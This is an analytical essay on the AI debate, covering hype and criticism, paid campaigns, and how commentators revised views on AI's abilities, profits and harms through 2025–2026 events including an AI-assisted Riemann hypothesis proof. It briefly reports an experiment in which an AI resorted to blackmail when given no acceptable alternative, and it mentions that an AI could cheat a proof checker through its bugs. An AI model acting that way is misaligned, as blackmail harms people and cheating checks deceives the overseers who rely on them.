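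Others had noticed the overlap earlier. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed out in 2023 that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were among those warning most loudly of an AI apocalypse. The article allowed that both men might believe their warnings, though a cynic could say the warnings kept their names in the press. Bareis, in *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, studied company websites, the writings and interviews of prominent technology figures, and New York Times articles about chatbots, and concluded that panic helped build up the hype. That supports Bender's point that frightening talk can help sell a product even if the frightened person has nothing to sell.

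In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, responds to three versions of the argument that AI companies warn of danger for their own benefit: to advertise their products, to distract attention from present harms such as plagiarism, or to win rules that only large companies can meet. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research.

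The survey shows that worry extends well beyond the companies. Alexander says that independent experts are "just as concerned", but the survey doesn't quite show this, because it would need a comparable figure for company staff. His other argument is stronger against the charge of insincerity. The heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry, though a sincere warning can still be useful to a company.

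### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a related charge against his fellow critics, accusing them of "criti-hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes him defining it as critical writing that is "parasitic upon and even inflates hype". A promoter says that a technology will transform society for the better. The critic agrees that it will transform society, but for the worse, and never asks whether it works.

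People can make the mistake of trusting a claim about AI's abilities because it suits their view of its social effects. A critic who warns that AI will soon replace every teacher may be relying on marketing material. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes Vinsel's 2024 follow-up, in which he complained that academics who say they care about harm keep focusing on fashionable technologies that few people use yet and neglect the ones that hurt people now.

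His complaint about choice of subject fits chatbots less well now that about half of American adults have used one. A critic who repeats a company's claim adds to the hype only if the claim is false, so somebody has to test the system before calling the criticism "criti-hype". Otherwise the word becomes a way to dismiss anyone who thinks that AI is both powerful and dangerous. Vice applied the idea to talk of AI ending the world, but people disagree about whether the systems could become that capable.

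### The double standard

In *How To Argue With An AI Booster* (2025), Ed Zitron complains of a "massive double standard" between sceptics and optimists. He says that sceptics face constant demands for proof and that any small counterexample is treated as defeating their whole case, while an optimist can take *AI 2027* seriously enough to write a New York Times feature about it.

Other critics report similar treatment. In *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, Glyph (2026) set rules for enthusiasts who wanted a debate, because the arguments had become upsetting. Marcus says that ridicule from Altman, Musk and other leading figures has brought him a lot of hate mail. So well-known critics, at least, do face pressure.

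People may not actually check sceptics more strictly. The programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron had called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu found that this claim rested on an outside estimate of Facebook's traffic, and that Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. Luu thinks people cite Zitron mainly so they can say that somebody has looked at the numbers. In Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a blogger critical of the industry regrets that the media keep using Zitron as the sceptic when more accurate people are available.

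Audiences are just as forgiving of optimists. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with being right 86 percent of the time, but when Luu checked the same predictions he put the figure at 7 percent. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted unlimited lifespans by 2011. Marcus complains that optimists never apologise for their mistakes, and in the same article he admits he was wrong about how soon AI would beat a test of language understanding. To explain the pattern, Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says that crisp and certain opinions attract a following and balanced ones don't. If so, audiences are forgiving confident people on both sides, which puts careful people at a disadvantage.

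Zitron also dismissed replies in advance. He cited an MIT report that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, then said that boosters would find a way to twist it. But boosters can fairly reply that the figure, like Suresh's stories of failed projects, bears far more on the commercial claim than on what the models can do.

Zitron defines AI boosters by behaviour that a reader can recognise. *The ugly pathologisation of 'AI boosters'* (Carrigan, 2025) quotes Zitron calling boosters "symbolically aligned" with AI, like fans of a football team. Zitron exempts programmers such as Simon Willison and Max Woolf, who use language models every day and don't badger anyone about it.

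Others stretched the term "booster". Watters, in *The Booster Shot*, welcomed Zitron's essay but said that arguing with boosters was like arguing with "addicts or cultists". Carrigan, who admires her work, feared that "booster" would come to mean anyone who willingly uses a language model. Some critics draw finer distinctions. *The AI Booster Tier List*, an episode of the podcast muckrAIkers, ranks boosters from good-faith enthusiasts to people with money at stake, much as Riley sorted the sceptics.

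Masley compared people who hate chatbots to a cult, and Watters made the same comparison about people who love them. In 2026, opponents of AI regulation were calling the safety movement a "doomer cult". The comparison shows that the writer has given up on persuading someone, but it provides very little evidence about who is right.

### No room for practical criticism

In 2023 the software writer Baldur Bjarnason described two "religions" in *The polarisation of AI discourse serves nobody except power*, one expecting machines with general intelligence to be wonderful and the other expecting a disaster. Between them, he wrote, there was "no space for critiques based on pragmatism or functionality". He thought the real danger was that people would rely on tools that don't do what their sellers claim. Someone who relies on software that is right 99 percent of the time may be poorly prepared for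 the remaining 1 percent.

He complained that studies of AI and programming used small, well-documented exercises that most programmers never do at work. He also argued that a 15 percent gain in productivity was no more than one would expect from the novelty of a tool and from people knowing that researchers were watching. These were good objections to raise in 2023, and committed believers in either camp had little reason to raise them.

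Bjarnason's explanation was partly about power. He quoted Meredith Whittaker's remark that believing that language models are capable aligns a person with some of the most powerful corporations on earth. Whittaker added that this didn't make the belief wrong or the person bad. Without that caveat, her remark would amount to rejecting a claim because of who likes it, and the same objection could be made to a sceptic whose doubts please a publisher in a copyright dispute.

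Two years later, Bjarnason had much less patience with the middle. In *The inevitability of anger*, he calls AI a right-wing political project that goes with a resurgence of fascism, and says that discussing the technology's good uses is meaningless until the bubble has deflated. He accuses technology writers who called AI "normal" and warned only about practical faults of posing as the reasonable alternative while attacking the critics. Some of them may have done so, but he gives the reader no way to tell a timid careerist from someone who honestly thinks AI is useful in places and faulty in others, which is roughly what he had thought himself.

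The same essay contains a more sympathetic account of how this happens. Bjarnason compares his argument, at nearly 2,500 words, with the version of a little over 100 words that he had posted on the social network Bluesky. The short version left out the reasons for his accusation, much as many descriptions of the other camp do by the time they reach readers.

### Who is paying?

In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who makes popular science videos, released one called *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*. She said a lobbying organisation that wouldn't name its funders had offered her a high fee and had already decided which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She turned the offer down. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?"), a 2026 Chinese article from 虎嗅网, reports that she described paid campaigns on both sides of the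 AI debate, most of which the public never learns about.

According to the article, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, put $8 million into advertisements in key American states. In one advertisement, a mother talks about her child's suicide. On the other side, the group Build American AI, backed by more than $140 million of political money, offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic post.

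Pinsker (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, a column on the conservative site PJ Media, counts warnings about AI among the age's "psyops", or psychological operations. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an article for the newsletter Model Republic, investigates who was spreading this accusation. It traces the surge in such accusations to 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts that had drawn 173 million views by late September.

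Johnston collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts through keyword searches and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as linking safety advocates to the "woke left". All nine spiked straight after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the industry supports. He concludes that the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

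The evidence shows that people with a stake in the matter were very active. It is weaker evidence of co-ordination, because a widely discussed resignation would also lead honest opponents to post at the same time. The method starts from accounts that pushed the story, so it can't show what share of all sceptics they were. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, and that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry. A few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype, a view much closer to Bender's than to Andreessen's.

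People can find a motive to explain almost anyone's view of AI. Longreads (2025), introducing a profile of Zitron in Wired, noted that he still works as a publicist, mostly for technology companies, including some AI companies. A critic could call him a hypocrite or say that he attacks AI to win attention for his business, while a supporter could say that he is brave enough to offend his own clients. Luu faced the opposite suspicion, that everyone who thinks AI works is a self-interested liar. He replied by listing his investments, mostly ordinary index funds, and mentioning that he once failed a phone interview at an AI laboratory.

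Undisclosed payment damages one kind of evidence. When a teacher or a scientist appears to have reached a view independently, viewers reasonably take it as a sign of what informed or ordinary people think, but it isn't one if somebody else scripted it. The mother in the advertisement may be telling the truth, whoever bought the airtime, but viewers can't judge from it how often such things happen, because the buyer decided how often they would hear about one.

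Messages can mislead in the same way without a hidden sponsor. The Chinese article mentions an Anthropic experiment in which AI resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time. The researchers had deliberately removed every acceptable alternative, and under normal conditions the rate was zero. Headlines and short videos reported the 96 percent without explaining this. Without reading what the researchers did, an alarmed reader who sees only the number will think the danger is proven, and an enthusiast who learns about the conditions may decide that the whole experiment was a stunt.

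## When evidence on one claim changed, did the camps revise only that claim?

Three events between August 2025 and November 2026 came close to testing the camps, because each brought news that bore mainly on one or two of the three claims. Commentators who judge the claims separately should have revised their view of each only to the extent that the news bore on it. People who hold the claims as a package would be tempted to revise all three views or none.

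The few writers discussed below are not a representative sample. Several are useful because they published dated opinions both before and after at least one of the events, which most people never do. Writers who quietly dropped a bad forecast left no record of doing so, so the published evidence probably makes commentators as a group look better than they are.

### August 2025: a disappointing model and a discouraging report

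OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman had compared talking to it with consulting an expert with a doctorate, but many users found it only slightly better than what they had. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose which version answered each question made it look even worse. But it was an improvement. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that GPT-5 could complete, half the time, programming tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, up from an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The launch disappointed people who had believed Altman, but it didn't show that progress had stopped.

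Later that month newspapers noticed the MIT report that Zitron would cite, with its figure of 95 percent. Its researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers and read accounts of more than 300 public AI projects. The figure concerned tools that companies had built or bought for one task. Sixty percent of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit.

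The other 95 percent therefore included the 80 percent of organisations that had never run a pilot. Among those that had, one in four succeeded. UnHerd, a British opinion site, later wrote that 95 percent of pilot projects had seen no positive return, a much worse result. The mistake was easy to make because the report's own summary had blurred the difference between all organisations and those that had run pilots.

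The same researchers found that about 40 percent of organisations had adopted ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that employees at more than 90 percent were using chatbots at work on their own initiative. This suggests that the technology is not useless. But the researchers blamed the failures mainly on the tools' inability to remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working, which is a limit on ability. The report was therefore mostly evidence about the commercial claim, with some evidence about the capability claim.

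Doubts about AI's abilities and doubts about its profits rose together that August. This was partly justified, because there was separate bad news for each claim and slower progress would also mean smaller profits. But UnHerd, looking back in February 2026, concluded from GPT-5 that making models bigger "no longer guaranteed improvements", and presented this alongside weak sales figures as if they were one finding. Sales would have been just as weak if GPT-5 had been brilliant but companies had been slow to use it.

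Some of AI's promoters changed only their view about money. About a week after the launch, Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited, but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. By October, Jeff Bezos had called AI "an industrial bubble" and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, had said much the same, as Derek Thompson (2025) reports in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*. These admissions were easy to make, because the founder of a giant company can say that prices are too high in general without saying that his own company is overpriced, and a crash might well remove some of his rivals.

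Derek Thompson, the journalist who had reported Jack Clark's forecast, listed the best reasons to believe in a bubble before arguing against one. One was that companies without products had enormous valuations. The startup Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation while refusing to tell most investors what it was making. Another was that spending on AI data centres in 2025 would be about $400 billion against revenue of about $60 billion, a ratio of between six and seven to one, compared with about four to one for telecom companies in the dot-com years and two to one for American railways in the 1870s. He also listed the scale of the spending, obscure accounting, and companies that invested in their own customers.

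Nothing on this list concerns what AI can do, so he could accept every item and still think highly of the technology. He gave a weaker reason for doubting that AI was a bubble. He had begun to worry that if everyone believed it was one, everyone might be wrong. But agreement among bankers isn't evidence for the opposite view, and he noticed that the same people were still buying the shares.

### February 2026: good news that hurt software companies

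The next change began with programmers. Ben Thompson, who analyses the technology business in his newsletter, Stratechery, traced it to December 2025, when agents from Anthropic and OpenAI began correctly finishing tasks that took hours. In *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026), he explained that an agent writes a program, runs it to see whether it works and tries again if it doesn't, without a person stepping in. Early in 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which let office workers use the same kind of agent without writing code. In February shares in office software companies fell.

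Investors had a clear reason to sell, because many software companies charge for each employee who uses their product, so a customer that needs fewer employees pays less. Microsoft responded with a plan that included an agent and cost $99 a month per person, about twice the price of its previous best plan. A customer with 1,000 staff on the old plan would pay about $50,000 a month. If agents let it manage with 600, its bill would fall to about $30,000 on the old plan but rise to about $59,000 on the new one. Microsoft gains as long as its customers cut fewer than about half their staff, though Ben Thompson thought it would have to share more of the money with Anthropic than it might like.

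News that AI could do more was therefore good for Anthropic, uncertain for Microsoft and bad for smaller software firms. People who equate AI's success with the success of technology shares had no consistent way to interpret it. The falls in software shares show that investors believed the agents worked, but investors' beliefs are no better evidence of what AI can do when software shares fall than when Nvidia's rise.

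Ben Thompson changed his mind about the commercial claim. He had accepted that AI might be a bubble and argued that bubbles can be useful, but in March he wrote, "I don't think we're in a bubble", and gave three main reasons. More computing power was fixing the models' weaknesses. One capable person could now direct many agents, so demand no longer depended on persuading millions of people to use AI. And companies would pay for agents because agents could increase sales as well as reduce costs. He added that his saying there was no bubble might itself be a sign of one.

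He revised the commercial claim in response to evidence about ability, and he explained how he got from one to the other. His reasoning has a gap, since customers can want more computing power than exists and still pay too little, or too late, to cover what the builders borrowed. Despite his enthusiasm for the technology, he was worried about its social effects. He expected a wave of lay-offs and thought there was "a good chance this is going to get ugly".

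UnHerd interpreted the same weeks very differently. A post by the startup founder Matt Shumer, "Something Big is Happening", had received 70 million views. UnHerd treated the new enthusiasm as a mixture of contagion and marketing, and concluded that "the illusion is actually the product". Its reasons included Shumer's record of doubtful claims, payments of up to $600,000 to influencers, and large donations to groups that warn of AI catastrophe.

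Those are fair reasons to ignore Shumer, but they have no bearing on whether an agent can finish a day's programming. The article had treated GPT-5's disappointing launch as evidence about ability, but it discussed no test of the new tools and focused on who was spreading the good news and why.

The two writers even agreed that few people who use AI for free become paying customers. UnHerd pointed out that only 3.3 percent of Microsoft's free users were doing so, and Ben Thompson said it had always been unrealistic for OpenAI to turn more than a small percentage of its users into subscribers. UnHerd took this as proof of weak demand, while Thompson expected the money to come from employers. Sales figures could settle that disagreement without either writer having to show that the other is foolish or dishonest.

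### November 2026: a scandal, a listing and a proof

Events in November came so quickly that their order matters. The dates and share prices in the table come mostly from *Nvidia's comeback bet*, an Associated Press report by Condon (2026). Those for Anthropic's listing come from Michael Parekh's newsletter.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November | Nvidia's shares begin a fall that takes off about a third in under two weeks |
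| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of affairs, one with an alleged Chinese spy |
| 19 November | Anthropic lists on the stock market at $83 a share and closes at $97.17, a value of $1.76 trillion |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI; the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is more than 10 percent below its recent high |
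| 23 November | Huang returns; Nvidia rises 31.5 percent in a day and the S&P 500 rises 4.7 percent |
| 26 November | The Bank of England warns about borrowing for AI |

This fall in share prices was little evidence about AI's abilities, because its immediate cause was a scandal about one man, but it was some evidence about the commercial claim. Huang had helped AI companies buy Nvidia's chips by agreeing to buy computing capacity from them in return, and many investors worried about what would happen to those companies without him. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026) reported that investors had doubted the returns on data centres before the scandal and still did after he came back.

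### What the forecasters wrote when prices fell

In *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), posted on 16 November, Gary Marcus said the AI bubble seemed to have finally popped. His earlier warning about Oracle had held up, as its shares had fallen about 61 percent since September 2025, when he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". His main reasons for thinking the bubble had popped were that Nvidia would stop financing its own customers and that companies making language models had no technical advantage that rivals couldn't copy. These are commercial reasons, and he didn't present the crash as proof that the models were weak.

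Ed Zitron, in *The NVIDIA Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), told readers the next day that Huang had resigned "and is not coming back". Huang was back six days later. Ben Thompson, from the other camp, had made a similar but smaller mistake. The summary of his 18 November article on Nvidia's earnings said that Huang "probably" wasn't returning. Their mistakes suggest that neither man's general view of AI helped much in predicting what a board of directors and a president would do.

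Ben Thompson changed his view on the bubble more than anyone. In August, five months after saying there wasn't one, he warned in *Nvidia's Risky Business* (Thompson, 2026) that Nvidia's new ways of raising money for its customers were making the AI boom significantly riskier. According to a Chinese report by 龙, *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？* ("Will the AI boom end as the 19th-century railway bubble did?"), he told a podcast that month that he believed in AI but worried about getting to the point where it earned enough. He said technology companies had used up their spare cash, then much of what they could borrow, and were starting to sell shares. He thought that if the money ran out before the revenue came, many people would suffer, but AI would carry on, as the railways had.

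On 16 November, the summary of Ben Thompson's *Obituaries* (2026) listed "the AI bubble" among the things that had ended with Huang's departure. In March, Thompson had said there was no bubble. Part of the contradiction is about the meaning of the word. He borrows the idea that a bubble gets many companies to build at once because each fears missing out, and he described Huang as having achieved this almost alone by persuading reluctant Asian suppliers that the boom was real. A person can call that a bubble and still think the spending justified, though the distinction would be of little use to a reader who bought shares because of the March essay.

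Throughout, he never lowered his opinion of the technology. In *Obituaries* he even gave its strength as one reason to worry about Nvidia. Programmers had long depended on Nvidia's software, which made it hard to switch to another company's chips, but language models now write software so well that he expected such advantages to disappear. As with the falls in February, AI's ability threatened an AI investor's money.

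Derek Thompson kept to his earlier view. On 17 November, he began his answer to the title question of *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (Thompson, 2026) with "No!" American share prices had risen about 135 percent since the end of 2019, and company earnings about 125 percent. Nvidia's shares cost less than 13 times its yearly earnings, whereas some dot-com companies had traded at several hundred times theirs. The price of renting one of Nvidia's older chips had risen more than 50 percent since December, whereas over 95 percent of the fibre-optic cable had lain unused after the dot-com crash.

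The rental price is his best evidence, because it shows that customers want the chips today. The earnings figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Nvidia's earnings come from other companies' spending, and the commercial claim is about whether those companies will ever earn the money back. Condon noted that Anthropic and many other buyers still made no profit. If they stopped buying, Nvidia's earnings would fall, and a price of 13 times last year's earnings could turn out to be very high.

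Derek Thompson also said that the case for a bubble wasn't hard to make, and named four pressures that could combine to burst one: Huang's exit, higher borrowing costs, signs of slower revenue growth at the leading labs, and an election that had strengthened AI's opponents. Like the warning signs he had listed a year earlier, these concern money and politics. He had responded carefully, becoming somewhat less confident about the commercial claim for commercial reasons.

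The historian of technology David Karpf was more patient than most critics. In *Is this what the final days of the dotcom boom felt like?* (Karpf, 2026), he recalled telling friends on Friday the 20th that the financial bubble might have burst, but that he wouldn't believe it until Tuesday at the earliest, because wealthy investors would spend the weekend looking for a rescue. The rescue came on Monday. Nvidia's shares fell by a third and then rose 31.5 percent, which left them about 12 percent below where they started, so by the end of the month neither "game over" nor "all is well" fitted the prices.

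Some of the clearest warnings about AI investment came from people who accept that the technology is a breakthrough. The economist Stephen Roach, in *More to the Story than Nvidia* (Roach, 2026), wrote that the problem was "not the technological breakthrough" but the returns investors expected from it. He cited plans for data centres worth about $10 trillion by 2032, or 3.6 percent of the American economy each year. Spending on canals, railways, electricity, highways and telecoms had averaged 1.1 percent. He concluded that the companies would never build all the planned data centres.

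The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The same summary said that AI's abilities had continued to grow since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the largest technology companies have more than $4 trillion of debts and other commitments. The Bank, which has no following to please, gave a different kind of answer on each of the three claims about AI's abilities, profits and harms.

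### The proof and the share price

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, implies that prime numbers are distributed almost as if at random, within a narrow margin of error. Many mathematicians considered it their most important unsolved problem. Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed that it was correct. The day after the announcement, YouGov asked whether AI would solve problems beyond the best human mathematicians, though by then the answer was already fairly clear.

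Almost nobody had expected the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus had predicted a solution in the 2040s in July, and around 2035 in the week before it came. Claude, asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, had put it at 0.05 percent. So this was large and surprising news about AI's ability in one field, and it arrived amid bad news about money.

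Two days later, Marcus, a leading sceptic, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), which counts against the charge of denial. In May, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, he had also called an AI result on an 80-year-old problem "clearly impressive". He disputed how far the achievement would carry over to other work.

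Marcus had three main reservations. The first was that Claude hadn't produced the proof alone. Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz quotes, partly supports this. Alpöge had found the simpler problem that suggested the method and steered the work towards it, but then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof. The letter describes several, including a crucial step that Claude suggested and that Alpöge thought would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

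Marcus's second reservation was that mathematics is unusual, because a computer can check a proof in a way that it can't check a business plan or a medical treatment. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods of this kind would help mathematics more than other fields, and he deserves credit for that. He also compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which changed little outside chess. That comparison is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software, and Lean can reject a bad step but doesn't supply the ideas.

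Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with Marcus about why it had worked. He said the methods should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making better AI. He compared the announcement to a company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade but made by a process that could enrich it further. The two men disagree about how much valuable work is easy to test, and AI research is the case that matters most. Kapoor and colleagues found that expert reviewers rejected papers by AI agents, which is some evidence for Marcus. But those reviewers were judging open-ended research, and programmers can measure whether a new training method makes a model better.

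Marcus's third reservation was that the proof didn't make AI profitable, and he was right that claims about ability and profit are separate. But he added that "the market seems to get all of this", because Anthropic's shares had hardly moved in after-hours trading. Six days earlier he had wondered whether there were enough "hopeful suckers" to buy those same shares. It is inconsistent to rely on investors' judgment after calling those who would buy the shares suckers.

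He also got the timing wrong. He wrote that the news broke just after the stock market closed on Friday, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted about it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) at 1:29 p.m. New York time, more than two hours before the close. Minutes later, a reader commented that Anthropic had lost 12 to 14 percent that day and told everyone to wait until investors "priced in" the proof. That reader made the same mistake as the railway investors. Another replied that the proof was cool but wouldn't pay the bills.

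Aaronson's post is about ability and its consequences, and doesn't mention profits. In the title he mocks "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues for systems that string together likely words without understanding them. So many people missed the joke and scolded him for insulting the models that he had to add an explanation. The proof refutes anyone who used the phrase to predict that such a system could never do original mathematics, but it doesn't show that Claude understands anything in Bender's sense.

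He pointed out that bugs in Lean had let people "prove" that 0 equals 1, and that an AI determined to cheat could probably exploit such a bug. But no AI result with a Lean certificate had ever needed retracting, so he bet that this proof would stand, and it did.

Mowshowitz, a safety-minded writer who thinks AI's abilities are growing dangerously fast, cautioned people on his own side. After the proof, bettors' odds that somebody would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50. He called this an overreaction, and thought the 16 percent chance they gave to a verified solution by the end of 2026 was also too high. He titled a later part of the article "The Market Does Not Care", so he had noticed that good news about AI's abilities had not raised prices.

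### From "it cannot" to "it should not"

In August, the claim that AI could not prove the Riemann hypothesis was true. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee told Claude to make a real attempt at a proof. Claude failed, though it improved a known result about how many of the relevant numbers obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* fairly reported that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been the week before, and the proof arrived about three months later.

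AI's critics were already proposing harder tests that summer, and so were people who work on AI. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that AI hadn't solved mathematics because the company's model wasn't building new branches of the subject. Raising the standard after each success is reasonable if people also admit, as Brown did, that AI passed the previous one.

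The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, mixes two kinds of objection. The factual one is that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct. Lean's communities confirmed the proof afterwards, and long human proofs rarely meet the standard of full certainty.

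The association also objected that nobody could claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, and that AI companies now controlled programs that had become "instruments of power in scientific research". It wants democratic oversight of those companies and mathematics that doesn't depend on them. The complaint about power doesn't rely on AI being weak. It gets stronger the better the proof is, because a company gains no power from a machine that can't do mathematics.

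In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe something without trusting anyone else, since in principle they can check it themselves. Mathematicians have usually explained why ordinary proofs work by saying that somebody could turn them into formal ones, with every step spelled out, and many regard formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI proofs may lead mathematicians to want a new ideal, a proof that people can share and understand.

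The wish for proofs that people can understand is an old one, which suggests that critics who raise it now are not just changing the rules after losing. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, philosophers and mathematicians complained at once that nobody could read the whole argument. De Toffoli and Duede also cite the Leiden Declaration, a set of principles on AI in mathematics that researchers wrote in June 2026, months before the Riemann proof. The wish for understanding is getting far more attention, though, now that critics can no longer argue that AI cannot do the mathematics.

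Their point about trust is weaker than it looks. Nobody can read 17.4 million lines, so a reader has to trust Lean, but anyone can run the checker, and experts can inspect how it works. That seems closer to checking a proof than to taking a colleague's word. An unreadable proof also settles whether the hypothesis is true, which matters to every mathematician who has proved a result that assumes it.

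The magazine's presentation of the essay goes further than the essay's argument. The headline puts "proof" in quotation marks, and the introduction concludes that mathematics isn't under threat. But the essay says that aspiring mathematicians fear nobody will need them, and redefining proof doesn't help people whose job was to find the old kind.

The objection about understanding could be met in time. Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument massively, and Aaronson thought mathematicians would need years to explain it in their own terms. If they turn it into something they can teach, it will meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard for a proof, but the company that made the first proof will be just as powerful, so the objection about power will remain.
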